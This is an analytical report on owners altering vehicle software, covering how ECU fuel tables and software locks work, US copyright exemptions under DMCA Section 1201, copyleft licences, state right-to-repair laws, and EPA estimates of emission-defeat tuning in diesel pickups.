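# Regulating Owner Modification of Vehicle Software: Open-Source Firmware, Public Safety and Street-Legal Rules

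## How vehicle software works and how owners change it

Modern cars use software on small computers to meter the fuel, time the spark and control the brakes, steering assistance and dashboard screen. With effort, an owner can alter or replace the software in many of these computers. People do so to repair a car, make it faster, add functions or remove the equipment that cleans its exhaust. Copyright, emissions and vehicle safety laws all affect the practice, as do the systems under which authorities in Europe and Japan approve a car model before its sale.

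Ford, for example, built the current Mustang's software to resist alteration, but Ford Authority's *S650 Ford Mustang Tuning Gets Huge Boost, FNV Encryption Unlocked* (2025) reported that the company HP Tuners began to support changes to the car's engine software in July 2025. The tuning shop Palm Beach Dyno advertised packages at $319 to $750 and said that it gained about 20 horsepower on its own car. An owner who installs such a package bears the risk to her engine, but people on the pavement breathe her exhaust, and other drivers rely on her car to accelerate and slow down predictably. The new software may leave the exhaust as clean as before or make it dirtier, and the car looks the same from outside either way.

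### Control units, the network and the tables

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that runs part of a vehicle, such as the engine, brakes or steering. A typical modern car has 70 to 100 of them, according to *How They Did It*, an analysis by Contag, Li and colleagues of the software that Volkswagen and Fiat cars used to evade emissions tests. The engine's ECU repeatedly reads sensors, calculates a response and drives an actuator such as a fuel injector or a valve.

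Shared wiring connects the units in networks, and vital functions usually use a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Each unit broadcasts short messages to every other unit on the same wires, and a number in each message identifies the kind of data it contains, such as wheel speed. In the original design, messages carry no proof of their origin, so a device added to the wires can imitate a factory unit. *Open Cars* (Determann and Perens, 2017), a law-review article on how far cars should be open to other companies' products, describes at least one network for the engine, traction and brakes and a second for entertainment.

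Firmware is the program stored in a control unit. The calibration is the set of numbers the firmware looks up, such as how much fuel to inject at a given speed and load. In the diesel control unit that Contag and colleagues studied, the supplier Bosch wrote the firmware and the carmaker set the calibration for each model. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. A tuner who changes only the calibration is therefore doing the same kind of work as the carmaker's engineers, but without their test facilities.

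A simple petrol engine shows how a number in a table becomes a gas in the exhaust. Many control units estimate the air entering the engine from pressure, engine speed and temperature. *Remapping and Simulation of EFI System for SI Engine Using Piggyback ECU* (2023) gives the standard formula, which for a four-stroke engine comes to

air per second = η × (p × V × N) ÷ (120 × R × T)

Here p is the air pressure in the intake, V the engine's displacement, N its speed in revolutions per minute, R the gas constant for air and T the temperature of the incoming air. The 120 is the 60 seconds in a minute multiplied by the two revolutions between intake strokes. Volumetric efficiency, η, is the share of the theoretical air charge that the engine actually draws in, and it comes from a table.

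In an illustrative example, a two-litre, four-cylinder engine runs at 3,000 revolutions per minute, with an intake pressure of 60 kilopascals and air at 27 °C. The theoretical air flow is 34.8 grams per second. The table lists 76 percent of that flow at 2,500 revolutions per minute and 84 percent at 3,500. Hondata's *Tuning speed/density fuel*, a manual for a tuning tool, explains that the firmware interpolates between entries. Here that gives 80 percent, or 27.9 grams of air per second. Petrol burns completely with about 14.7 times its mass of air, so the engine needs 1.9 grams of fuel per second, or 19 milligrams for each of its 100 injections per second.

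If a tuner raises both entries by a tenth, each injection grows to 21 milligrams while the amount of air stays the same, so the air-fuel ratio falls from 14.7 to 13.4. There is then too little oxygen to burn all the fuel completely, and more carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel leave the cylinders. General Motors produced this effect in its Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995. To fix a stalling problem, the software enriched the mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, and the cars exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. Contag and colleagues report an $11 million fine and a recall.

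In gentle driving, a factory control unit would cancel much of the tuner's change to the fuel tables. A sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust after combustion, and the firmware adjusts the fuel until the air-fuel ratio is back on target, a mode called closed loop. At full throttle, the firmware typically relies on its tables without that correction. Hondata notes that both modes use the same fuel tables, so an altered value can be harmless in town but matter a good deal at full throttle on a motorway slip road.

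### Four ways of changing how a car behaves

The least invasive way to change a vehicle's software is to alter its calibration. The altered calibration is called a tune, a term that also covers firmware altered to change the vehicle's performance. The owner needs an adapter for the car's diagnostic port, a program to load the file, and either the skill to choose new numbers or a finished file from a tuner. Someone also has to know what each number does. Bosch's technical descriptions and the files that label each table are not meant for the public, but Contag and colleagues obtained them from tuners' websites, where enthusiasts trade them. A tune can change anything the tables control, including fuel, spark timing, exhaust gas recirculation and the thresholds at which the car reports a fault. Reloading the original file restores the original behaviour but does not repair any engine damage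 the tune caused.

Replacing the firmware of a factory control unit lets the owner change the logic as well as the numbers, including the checks that the unit runs on its own sensors. This is much harder than changing the numbers alone, because manufacturers do not normally publish the source code and a substitute has to perform every function of the original. People therefore mostly patch a copy of the factory program, which requires the copy, tools to translate it into readable instructions, and time. AI is reducing the time. *Reading Jeep ECUs With AI And Arduino* (Skyforest, 2026) describes an owner who used the AI coding agent Claude Code and other hobbyists' disassembled Chrysler code to build a scanner that reads fault codes and tests actuators on an old Jeep Cherokee. He did not change the Jeep's firmware, but understanding a unit is the first step in changing it. To restore the original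 firmware, an owner needs an intact copy of it and a control unit that still starts after a failed attempt.

An owner can also replace the engine's control unit with one that has an open design. Two projects, rusEFI and Speeduino, offer open-source engine-control software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Speeduino's manual page *Fuel (VE) table* (2020) describes a table much like the one in the example above. Each entry in Speeduino's table is a percentage of a fixed "required fuel" quantity. A rusEFI owner can write a new function, whereas the buyer of a closed controller can only ask the vendor for it, as MotoIQ, a car-tuning magazine, points out. Owners do not have to program, because rusEFI supplies ready-made firmware, but they do need wiring and a calibration that suits their engine. The rusEFI project page lists a base-model board at $175.

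How easily an owner can return to the factory unit depends on the board. Some rusEFI boards require custom wiring, while the Hellen series uses the same connector as the factory unit, so the owner can swap them. According to rusEFI's *Open Source?*, the firmware is fully open, but most of these plug-in boards are not. At the start of 2023, some rusEFI members who wanted an easier product founded FOME, a fork (a changed version of an open-source program, maintained by someone other than the original author). For a regulator, this means that two cars with identical boards may run firmware from different groups.

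The project's wiki warns that rusEFI is "NOT for emissions controlled or safety critical applications" and lists race cars, snow blowers and stationary engines as its proper uses. This seems inconsistent with the plug-in boards for Volkswagen and Hyundai models. The warning also has no technical effect, since the board will run a road car's engine as readily as a race car's.

The remaining method is to add a device and leave all the factory software in place. A "piggyback" unit alters the signals that pass between the engine's control unit and its sensors or injectors. Tuners have used piggyback and interceptor controllers on the current Chevrolet Corvette, whose engine control unit is encrypted, according to Muscle Cars & Trucks' *The S650 Mustang Features Fortified Cybersecurity That The Previous Model Didn't Have*. Other devices send commands on the CAN bus, which is how openpilot, an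 open-source driver-assistance program, steers cars. The owner needs the device, a harness that fits the car and factory units that accept the device's messages. On a car with factory lane keeping and automatic cruise control, such a device can control the steering, accelerator and brakes within the limits the receiving units enforce. Unplugging it restores the car in minutes, so an owner can remove it before an inspection.

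### Software locks

A software lock stops others from reading or replacing a manufacturer's firmware. Encryption scrambles the program so that nobody without the key can read it. A digital signature is a number that the manufacturer computes from the firmware with a secret key, and a control unit that checks signatures will not run a program whose signature is invalid. With message authentication, control units attach a short code to the messages they send over the CAN bus, and receiving units ignore any message without a valid code. The 2024 Ford Mustang combines these measures. The Drive's *Here's Why The New 2024 Ford Mustang Will Be Harder To Tune* reported that its modules must authenticate to one another. A magazine report excerpted in Slashdot's *Automakers Are Locking the Aftermarket Out of Engine Control Units* said that the car can respond to altered code by shutting down one system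 or the whole vehicle.

People disagree about why manufacturers have tightened the locks. Feder (2026) gives the motive as profits or security, "depending who you ask", in the introduction to *Automakers Keep Locking Your Car's Brain. Tuners Keep Breaking In*, an October 2026 interview with the head of AutoTuner USA, which makes tools for opening locked control units. There is evidence for both motives.

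A car that receives updates over the air gives attackers a way in that older cars lacked, and it holds personal data. Even an HP Tuners executive cited that data as a reason for encryption, in the report that Slashdot excerpted. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road safety regulator, encourages carmakers to tighten access to firmware, as Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles* reported. The Mustang's chief engineer, Ed Krenz, told Muscle Cars & Trucks that the new restrictions were "Regulatory driven" and common to all carmakers, but he did not name a rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency had also stepped up emissions enforcement against the aftermarket, the trade in other companies' parts and programs for vehicles already sold, and GoAuto (2022) described carmakers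 as "responding in advance".

The same companies also have a commercial motive, since some sell their own modifications. Ford offers calibrations for several models, with a warranty if a dealer or certified technician installs them. Dodge's chief executive said owners of its electric muscle cars should "modify them through us". General Motors was stricter. MotorBiscuit reported that the Corvette's chief engineer refused to give outsiders the keys to the car's control units and expected the best tuners to work it out for themselves.

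One lock can serve all these purposes, so a manufacturer's choice of who gets access is better evidence of its motive than the lock itself. Protecting a car against a remote attacker does not obviously require shutting out an owner who is sitting in it, and by planning to admit "authorized" tuners, Ford concedes that outside access can be compatible with security. In practice, the Mustang's locks delayed independent tunes, which arrived less than three years after Ford unveiled the car in September 2022.

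### Repair, performance, new features and removal of emission controls

AutoTuner sells a tool for accessing the software in a control unit, but others write the tunes. The same tool can therefore serve a mechanic, a racer and someone who wants to disable a pollution filter. Debates about owners' rights tend to treat these people as one group.

Repair returns a car to its certified configuration, the hardware and software with which it passed emissions certification. The work itself often requires software. A mechanic may need a manufacturer's program to find a failed sensor, release an electronic parking brake or pair a new part with the car, as Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Closing Shop*. In their survey of independent repair shops, 88 percent of mechanics had turned work away in the past year because they lacked such software. The three work for groups that campaign for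 repair rights, so the figure comes from one side of the argument, but there is no doubt that carmakers can withhold repair data and tools, as Fortune (2026) also described. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has answered that modern cars are too complicated for home mechanics, according to Ahmed (2026). His argument is about skill, so it has less force against professional workshops.

Performance tuning deliberately changes the certified configuration. It need not remove any emission control, and its effect on the exhaust depends on the settings chosen, so only measurement can show whether a given tune is clean. Owners also modify software to add features. In *Hacking Infotainment*, Trez (2020) describes how volunteers around the world helped him build an open-source tool that alters the entertainment software in Mazdas from 2014 to 2019. Changing this software does not affect the exhaust.

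People who remove emission controls have practical reasons. A diesel particulate filter has to burn off its soot about every 500 kilometres, for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, and may need service if the car makes only short trips. One kind of catalyst for nitrogen oxides uses extra fuel each time it regenerates, and another needs refills of urea solution. Contag and colleagues list these burdens to explain why carmakers cheated, and owners face the same ones. GoAuto reported that before software locks became stricter, tuners could modify or remove oxygen sensors, exhaust gas recirculation and the fault codes that would have revealed the change. The owner saves money and trouble while other people breathe the pollution, so a right to repair does not by itself justify using the same tools to remove emission controls.

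### What each kind of software can harm

Entertainment software is the least hazardous. It usually runs on its own network, and a fault in it mostly just disables the screen, though a video playing in front of the driver can be a dangerous distraction. Engine software is more hazardous. The harm it causes is usually pollution, which is small for each car and spread over many people, so nobody notices it at the time. Brake and steering software is the most hazardous because one wrong command can kill someone within seconds.

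The categories in this ranking overlap. Some rusEFI boards operate an electronic throttle, so an error in engine software can make a car accelerate when it should not. Stability control, the anti-skid system that the United States and the European Union require on new cars, brakes individual wheels and also cuts engine power by sending a message over the CAN bus. A replacement engine controller that ignores this message weakens stability control, even though the controller's maker did not modify that system.

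The owner's aim also doesn't determine how hazardous a change is. A mechanic who releases an electronic parking brake to change the pads is doing an ordinary repair, but the job involves sending commands to one of the most dangerous control units in the car. Deleting a particulate filter may not involve the brakes.

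## Software locks, copyright and the right of access

In the United States, an owner can break copyright law by getting past a software lock, even if she changes nothing in the car. Firmware is a copyrighted work, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to such a work. The section also forbids selling or supplying tools and services designed mainly for circumvention.

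A person can violate Section 1201 without making an illegal copy, though federal appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required one in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and wilful violation for commercial gain is a crime.

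Congress also provided for temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, exempts types of work whose lawful use the ban hinders or is likely to hinder in the next three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Whoever asks for an exemption must show that the use probably infringes no copyright and that the ban substantially harms that use. The Register then weighs five factors. Four concern the availability, educational use and market value of copyrighted works, and the fifth, which covered most of the dispute over cars, is anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

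### The 2015 case for tinkering

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for a vehicle exemption, which the Copyright Office labelled Class 21, in the review that ended in 2015. Its *Comment of Electronic Frontier Foundation* used "tinkering" to cover diagnosis, repair and modification, and most of its examples were modest. An owner who fits gears of a different size has to update the computer, or the speedometer will read wrong. Other owners adjust an engine for high altitude, make the headlights come on with the wipers, or cap the car's speed before lending it to a teenager. EFF also pointed out that Ford had sued Autel, an independent maker of diagnostic tools, in 2014 for decrypting a collection of vehicle data.

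The first of EFF's two legal arguments was fair use, the rule that lets people use copyrighted material without permission for certain purposes. EFF relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a games company to copy a rival's entire program to learn how to make compatible games. EFF argued that tinkerers likewise copy firmware to learn how it works. It said they have to copy all of it because the relevant instruction could be anywhere, and that they take no sales from the manufacturer because nobody buys engine firmware separately.

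The second part was Section 117 of the Copyright Act, which lets someone who owns a copy of a program duplicate or adapt it as an essential step in using it with a machine. This raised the question of who owns the copy inside a car. General Motors (2015) accused EFF of confusing ownership of the vehicle with ownership of its software. The carmakers could produce licence agreements only for entertainment systems and for telematics, which exchanges data with the car over a mobile network. At the hearing, GM's representative said licensing all the other control units would be "very difficult, if not impossible".

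The Register sided with EFF on both points. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), she found that many of the proposed uses were probably fair and that in many cases vehicle owners also owned their copies of the control software. She called the carmakers' predictions of damage to vehicle sales speculative because people had modified cars long before cars had computers.

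### Objections from carmakers and regulators

GM's main argument was that control units are meant to run as built. They operate the brakes, steering and airbags, and the locks help keep them compliant with federal rules. GM gave the example of an owner who disables the airbags and their warning light, then sells the car to someone who cannot know. The tractor maker John Deere objected that an exemption would encourage people to defeat environmental controls and would erode public trust in vehicles. The carmakers also submitted a letter from the National Network to End Domestic Violence, which feared that abusers could use vehicle systems to track their victims.

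The used-car problem is serious, and the two sides argued about how to solve it. EFF proposed that manufacturers publish a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of a file, for every version of their firmware. A repair shop could then compare the car's checksum with the official one. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers called this a massive undertaking and said that a moderately skilled hacker could program the control unit to report the correct checksum anyway. That is a good objection to relying on altered software to report its own checksum. The objection is weaker if the shop can read the memory directly and calculate the checksum on its own equipment, but a lock that prevents reading makes this impossible. In its answers after the hearing, General Motors added that cars change hands so often that a first owner's honest disclosure would probably not reach later owners.

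GM also argued that nobody needed to break a lock to repair a car. Under an agreement the industry signed in 2014, carmakers sell independent shops the diagnostic information they give their dealers. GM's subscription service also let customers download official GM software and load it into their cars. This was a strong argument about repair, although the agreement left out tractors, motorcycles and some manufacturers. But these options did little for owners who wanted to modify their vehicles' software. The Register found that manufacturers' tools allowed changes only within limits the manufacturers had set.

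Three regulators wrote to the Copyright Office between July and September 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed any exemption. Judging from its enforcement work, it said that people mostly altered engine software to gain power or save fuel, and that such changes often increased emissions. It was already pursuing companies that sold products to defeat emission controls, and thought it could do so more effectively if breaking the locks remained illegal. The California Air Resources Board doubted that repairers needed an exemption and expected emissions programmes to rely increasingly on locks.

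The Department of Transportation, which oversees the road safety regulator NHTSA, raised a different concern, that a modified car endangers cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars, yet federal safety law does not directly regulate many of the vehicle functions their safety depends on. The federal ban on disabling safety equipment also applies only to manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses, not to owners.

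### Whether copyright should do the work of safety law

EFF replied that copyright is the wrong tool. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop*, a commentary on the EPA's letter, argued that if the government wants to ban changes to car software, it should pass a law specifically about them and debate it in public. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office in these reviews, also thought that safety and environmental regulators should enforce their own rules. Ditlow agreed in *Vehicle Owners Given Legal Access to Computer Software in Their Cars*, welcoming the exemption on behalf of the Center for Auto Safety because other laws already forbade repair shops to disable safety or emission controls.

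This reply is convincing on emissions. The EPA's letter cited the tampering ban in the Clean Air Act, so the agency was asking for a second prohibition to make the first easier to enforce. The reply is weaker on safety because of the gap the Department of Transportation had just described. An owner who rewrites her own steering software may break no federal safety rule, and Ditlow's argument about repair shops does not cover her.

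Section 1201 is a poor substitute for a safety rule, which would have to distinguish changes by their danger to other people. It protects a software lock on a heated seat as firmly as one on the brakes. It also gives the power to sue to the copyright owner, typically a manufacturer or its supplier, which can forbid harmless changes while permitting dangerous ones that it sells.

The Volkswagen scandal also weakened the carmakers' case. The EPA wrote its letter on July 17, 2015, and in September it announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesels to cheat in emissions tests. EFF argued that the DMCA had shielded the cheating code from investigation. That argument is only partly persuasive, since researchers exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on the road, which requires no access to the code. But the scandal did show that software locks can hide violations by manufacturers as well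 as prevent violations by owners.

### The exemption and its revisions

The Register found that two factors favoured an exemption, two were neutral and one weighed against it. She recommended granting it with limits, and the Librarian agreed. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2015), allowed the "authorized owner" of a car, truck or tractor to break a lock where this was a necessary step in the "diagnosis, repair or lawful modification of a vehicle function".

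Several limits narrowed the exemption considerably. It did not cover software designed mainly for telematics or entertainment, because EFF had offered little evidence that owners needed access and carmakers feared unauthorized access to the music, films and subscriptions on those systems. It did not protect a mechanic or friend who broke the lock for the owner. It also did not apply if breaking the lock violated any other law, including EPA and Department of Transportation regulations. An owner who broke a lock to disable her car's emission controls could thus violate both the Clean Air Act and the DMCA. Finally, nobody could use the exemption for the first twelve months, to give other agencies time to prepare. It took effect in October 2016 and came up for review two years later.

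In 2018 the Copyright Office removed two of these limits. It extended the exemption to telematics and entertainment software, because cars had become so integrated that a mechanic could hardly diagnose one without going through those systems. The exemption excluded programs accessed through a separate subscription and did not permit access to other copyrighted works such as films. The Office also dropped the requirement that owners do the work themselves, but it left open whether a business that broke locks for customers was providing an illegal service.

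The 2021 text extended the exemption to boats. Owners who broke an EPA rule no longer automatically lost the exemption, but they could not use it as a defence to liability under other laws, including those of the EPA and the Department of Transportation. This separated copyright from pollution control more clearly, though not completely, because the exemption still covered only "lawful" modification.

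By the 2024 review, renewing the vehicle exemption had become routine. The Copyright Office planned from the outset to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian renewed the vehicle exemption and added a second one, which lets owners, lessees and people acting for them bypass locks to read, store and share a vehicle's operating data. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, a suppliers' group that had opposed EFF in 2015, asked for the new exemption.

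The U.S. Copyright Office opened its next review of exemptions with a notice on June 9, 2026, and set an August 24 deadline for renewal petitions, according to its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. It issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. The Office says exemptions that the Librarian renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### A right without a tool

The Librarian of Congress can suspend the ban on breaking a software lock but not the ban on supplying tools or services for breaking one. The Register of Copyrights said so in 2015, and EFF had conceded the point in its filing on security research. Congress solved this problem for mobile phones in 2014 with the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which lets someone else unlock a phone at the owner's direction, but it has passed no such law for cars.

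Many control units send a number and release their firmware only if the reply is correct. EFF wrote that a computer needs a little over a week to find a 16-bit reply by trying every possibility. There are 65,536 possibilities, so at one attempt every ten seconds the search takes at most about seven and a half days. A 32-bit reply has about 4.3 billion possibilities, and at the same pace the search could take more than 1,300 years. In practice, somebody extracts the secret needed to compute the reply from a dealer's diagnostic tool or an official update and builds it into a product. An owner who can't do this herself has to buy the product, and its seller has no exemption.

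Companies nevertheless sell such tools openly, as HP Tuners and AutoTuner do. One reason is that Section 1201 has a permanent exception for making independently written programs work with existing ones, which also covers sharing the means of doing so. It is unclear how far this exception covers a tool that unlocks a control unit so that a tuner can load new fuel tables. The uncertainty favours manufacturers, because a large company can threaten a lawsuit that a small toolmaker can't afford to fight. As a result, tools are available for popular cars but often not for rare ones.

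### Copyleft licences and locked cars

Copyright can also give owners rights over software. A copyleft licence is an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes the program to pass on the same freedoms. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, the operating system core that many entertainment systems use.

A lock can make those freedoms useless. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, raised this problem with the Copyright Office in the same 2015 review, using televisions as its example. The leading Samsung, Sony and LG sets all ran systems based on Linux, so their owners had a licence to change much of the code, but encryption stopped them from installing their changes. Despite that licence, owners needed an exemption to bypass the lock. The Librarian granted one for televisions, partly because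 nobody disputed that altering the open-source programs was lawful.

Version 2 of the GPL, from 1991, requires a manufacturer to supply the source code and the scripts that control its installation. On the usual reading, it does not require the manufacturer to supply a signing key. TiVo, which made digital video recorders, published its modified Linux code but built the recorders to reject any version that TiVo had not signed.

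The Free Software Foundation wrote version 3, released in 2007, partly in response. A company that sells a consumer product containing version 3 code must give the buyer "Installation Information", meaning the methods, authorisation keys and other information needed to install and run a modified version on that product. The information must be sufficient to ensure that the modified program does not stop working merely because it was changed. The licence defines a consumer product as personal property normally used for personal, family or household purposes, so a private car qualifies. The same duty applies if the company leases the car instead of selling it.

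Other clauses limit the requirement. The manufacturer does not have to provide a warranty, support or updates for the modified program, and it may cut the product off from a network if the change harms the network. It also does not have to provide a key if the code is in permanent memory that even the manufacturer cannot rewrite. But a company that distributes version 3 code gives up its legal power to forbid circumvention by people exercising their rights under the licence. This waiver is in effect an exemption from Section 1201 for that code, and it does not expire after three years.

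Carmakers generally keep code under version 3 of the GPL out of locked systems, for both practical and legal reasons. A manufacturer that signs the firmware of an entire model range with one key cannot give that key to one buyer without exposing every other car. It could issue a separate key for each car, but would then have to run that system for the life of the vehicles. Either way, it would be helping owners alter a product for which it answers to regulators and, after a crash, possibly to a court. A manufacturer would breach version 3 if its car shut down on detecting altered code, as the 2024 Mustang reportedly can, and the licence covered the altered program. Manufacturers can easily avoid the conflict because Linux remains under version 2 and many other programs have licences with no copyleft condition.

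Mark Shuttleworth, founder of the Linux company Canonical, and Eben Moglen, a law professor who helped draft version 3, proposed a compromise in *Automotive Software Governance and Copyleft* (2018). They argued that carmakers could use version 3 software and still meet their safety and security duties if they packaged it differently. Their model was Canonical's snap format, in which each program is a separate signed package and the operating system restricts what it can reach. An owner could then replace a copyleft package while the rest of the car's software stayed as the manufacturer had signed it. Signatures would also make the replacement visible, which would help with GM's problem of a second owner who doesn't know the software was changed.

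The proposal suits a dashboard computer, which has the memory and the operating system to isolate programs from one another. It suits an engine control unit less well, because the firmware there is often a single program on a small processor. Isolation can stop a new engine program from interfering with the brakes, but it can't ensure that the engine burns fuel cleanly.

The version 3 requirement also applies to small sellers. A company that sells consumers engine controllers running someone else's version 3 firmware may not lock the buyer out, even to assure a regulator that nobody will alter an approved tune.

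### Access laws in Massachusetts and Maine

Owners who may lawfully break a software lock still need a way to do it. Access laws instead require manufacturers to provide access, at least for repair. Massachusetts passed such a law in 2013, and the industry's 2014 agreement extended its terms to the whole country. Carmakers had to offer owners and independent shops the same diagnostic and repair information that dealers received, for vehicles from model year 2002 onwards. For vehicles from model year 2018 onwards, mechanics would be able to connect to the vehicle with an ordinary computer and a standard interface.

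These terms largely left out telematics, and carmakers were by then moving diagnostic data onto mobile networks. In November 2020 about 75 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a second law. Starting with model year 2022, it required manufacturers that sold cars with telematics to provide an open, standardised platform that let owners access their car's mechanical data from a phone. With the owner's permission, an independent shop could read the same data and send commands to the car for maintenance, diagnosis and repair.

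The power to send commands caused most of the trouble. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued within weeks of the vote, arguing that federal safety and clean air law overrode the state law. The law was meant to give owners more access, but Subaru and Kia responded by switching off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts, and some buyers lost functions such as remote starting.

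In June 2023 NHTSA sided with the carmakers, writing to 22 manufacturers that federal safety law overrode the Massachusetts requirement and that they should not comply with it. It reasoned that open remote access would let an attacker anywhere in the world send commands to steering, brakes and accelerators, possibly in many cars at once. The agency changed its position in an August letter to the state. It accepted that a manufacturer could comply safely by offering access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, and said that carmakers would need reasonable time to build it.

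NHTSA's concern about remote access was sound, because a flaw in an internet platform could expose every car connected to it, while a mechanic with a cable can endanger only the car in front of her. But carmakers already operate such platforms. GM told the Copyright Office in 2015 that its OnStar service could remotely slow a stolen car or stop its engine from starting. The state's law would have given more people remote access, adding to a risk that the manufacturers had created. Short-range access gives a repair shop most of what it needs without that added risk, but it does not let the shop diagnose a car that is still on the road, as dealers can.

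A federal judge ruled for Massachusetts in February 2025, finding that the carmakers had not shown that federal law overrode the state's. The Alliance appealed. By then Maine had a similar law, which about 84 percent of its voters had approved in November 2023. Maine's law also calls for an independent body to manage access to vehicle data, so that neither the carmakers nor the repair shops control the system. The Alliance sued in Maine too, in early 2025.

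### Federal bills and the price of access

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the REPAIR Act in 2025, after earlier versions had failed. The bill would give owners and the shops they choose access to vehicle data. It would also forbid carmakers from using technical or legal barriers to withhold the data and tools that repairers and makers of compatible parts need. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

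Campaigners were still asking for these powers in late 2026. Tsui (2026) reported in *Do Independent Shops Have The Same Vehicle Data Access As Dealerships?*, published in July, that repair laws still did not fully cover telematics. In *Closing Shop*, published in November, Wiens and colleagues called on legislators to give owners control of their wireless data and to stop manufacturers from requiring secure gateways for ordinary repairs. These gateways are locks between the diagnostic port and the rest of the car. They also want free service information and basic diagnostic software, and a price cap on other software of $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car.

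*Closing Shop* objects to the cost of using manufacturers' repair software as much as to refusals of access. It estimates that about one in five repairs at independent shops needs this software, and that a mechanic spends 1.25 hours on each of those repairs buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. Nationally, it estimates that this takes 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion at typical shop rates, or roughly $145 an hour. The total depends heavily on mechanics' own estimates of their time, so a small error in those estimates would change it by billions of dollars. *Closing Shop* also links repair software to the price of car insurance, which has risen by 122 percent since 2012, compared with 40 percent for consumer prices generally. That comparison is weak evidence about software, because insurance prices also depend on crashes, medical bills and the cost of parts.

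Even if legislators adopted all of these proposals, a tuner would gain little. The Massachusetts law limits the data and commands it opens to maintenance, diagnosis and repair, and the REPAIR Act would not require carmakers to accept firmware that owners had altered. A shop with full access could replace a failed sensor, clear the fault code and reload the official calibration. Similarly, GM's subscription service, as the company described it in 2015, let customers recalibrate a car for a new feature if the result met GM's validation requirements. Someone who wants to load her own calibration still needs a tuner's tool, and she depends on the "lawful modification" clause of an exemption that expires in October 2027 unless the Librarian of Congress renews it.

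## What altered vehicle software has been shown to do

The regulators who opposed a copyright exemption in 2015 predicted that altered vehicle software would increase air pollution and make roads more dangerous. Researchers have since measured considerable pollution from altered software in several countries. Its effect on crashes is mostly unknown, and the clearest evidence of danger on the road comes from security experiments.

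### The count of altered pickups

The largest count covers American diesel pickups with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds. EPA estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that people had removed the emission controls from 557,478 of these trucks between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 percent of the trucks in this class built with these controls. Over the rest of their working lives, the altered trucks would emit about 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and about 5,400 extra tons of soot.

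EPA reached its figure of half a million trucks by counting software sales in records that its investigators had gathered in enforcement cases, not by inspecting trucks. A modern diesel almost always needs a "delete tune" to run without its emission controls. The tune stops the control unit from reacting to the missing parts and keeps the warning light off. Sellers typically tie each tune to one vehicle identification number, so EPA counted each sale as one truck.

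The tunes' makers supplied sales figures for 18 product lines. For another 27, EPA had only distributors' records. It assumed that these records covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of a product's sales, depending on how many other shops offered the product, and scaled the numbers up accordingly. Without the scaling, the total is 352,109 trucks, or 9 percent of the class.

The count could be too low or too high. EPA left out 12 product lines for which it had no figures, and all tunes that change the engine's settings while leaving the hardware working. But some buyers may never have installed the tune, and a truck counts twice if its second owner bought a different one. Outsiders can't check the total because EPA did not publish the sales records. The agency also warned that the figure is not a national rate of tampering. In December 2025, it was still citing the tonnages on the web page for its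 *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*.

According to the records, about half of the trucks were no more than three years old when someone altered them, which is early for a filter or catalyst to wear out. So many of these owners probably wanted more power or lower running costs rather than to avoid a repair bill.

### What one altered truck adds

EPA's figures rest partly on tests in which trucks ran on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a vehicle drive in place. With all their emission controls removed or disabled, the pickups emitted 8 to 10 grams of NOx per mile over the standard federal driving cycle. EPA puts a modern diesel pickup with working controls at 0.2 grams. If each truck covers 12,000 miles a year, an illustrative figure, then:

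altered truck: 9 g × 12,000 = 108 kg of NOx a year

compliant truck: 0.2 g × 12,000 = 2.4 kg of NOx a year

108 ÷ 2.4 = 45

By this calculation, one altered truck pollutes as much as 45 compliant ones. The mileage affects the kilograms but not the ratio.

The ratio is lower when altered trucks are compared with trucks as they perform on the road. Meyer and Bernard (2024), in *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States*, analysed more than 360,000 roadside readings from Colorado and Virginia. Chevrolet and GMC pickups certified to the newer light-duty standard emitted roughly what the standard allows. Ford F-250s and F-350s from before model year 2020 emitted about 1.2 to 1.6 grams per mile, three or four times the upper end of the permitted range. One altered truck emits as much NOx as only six to eight of those Fords. Ageing, faults, tampering and the factory's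 own software could all have contributed to the Fords' high emissions, but the readings can't be used to determine the cause, and the average may include some altered trucks.

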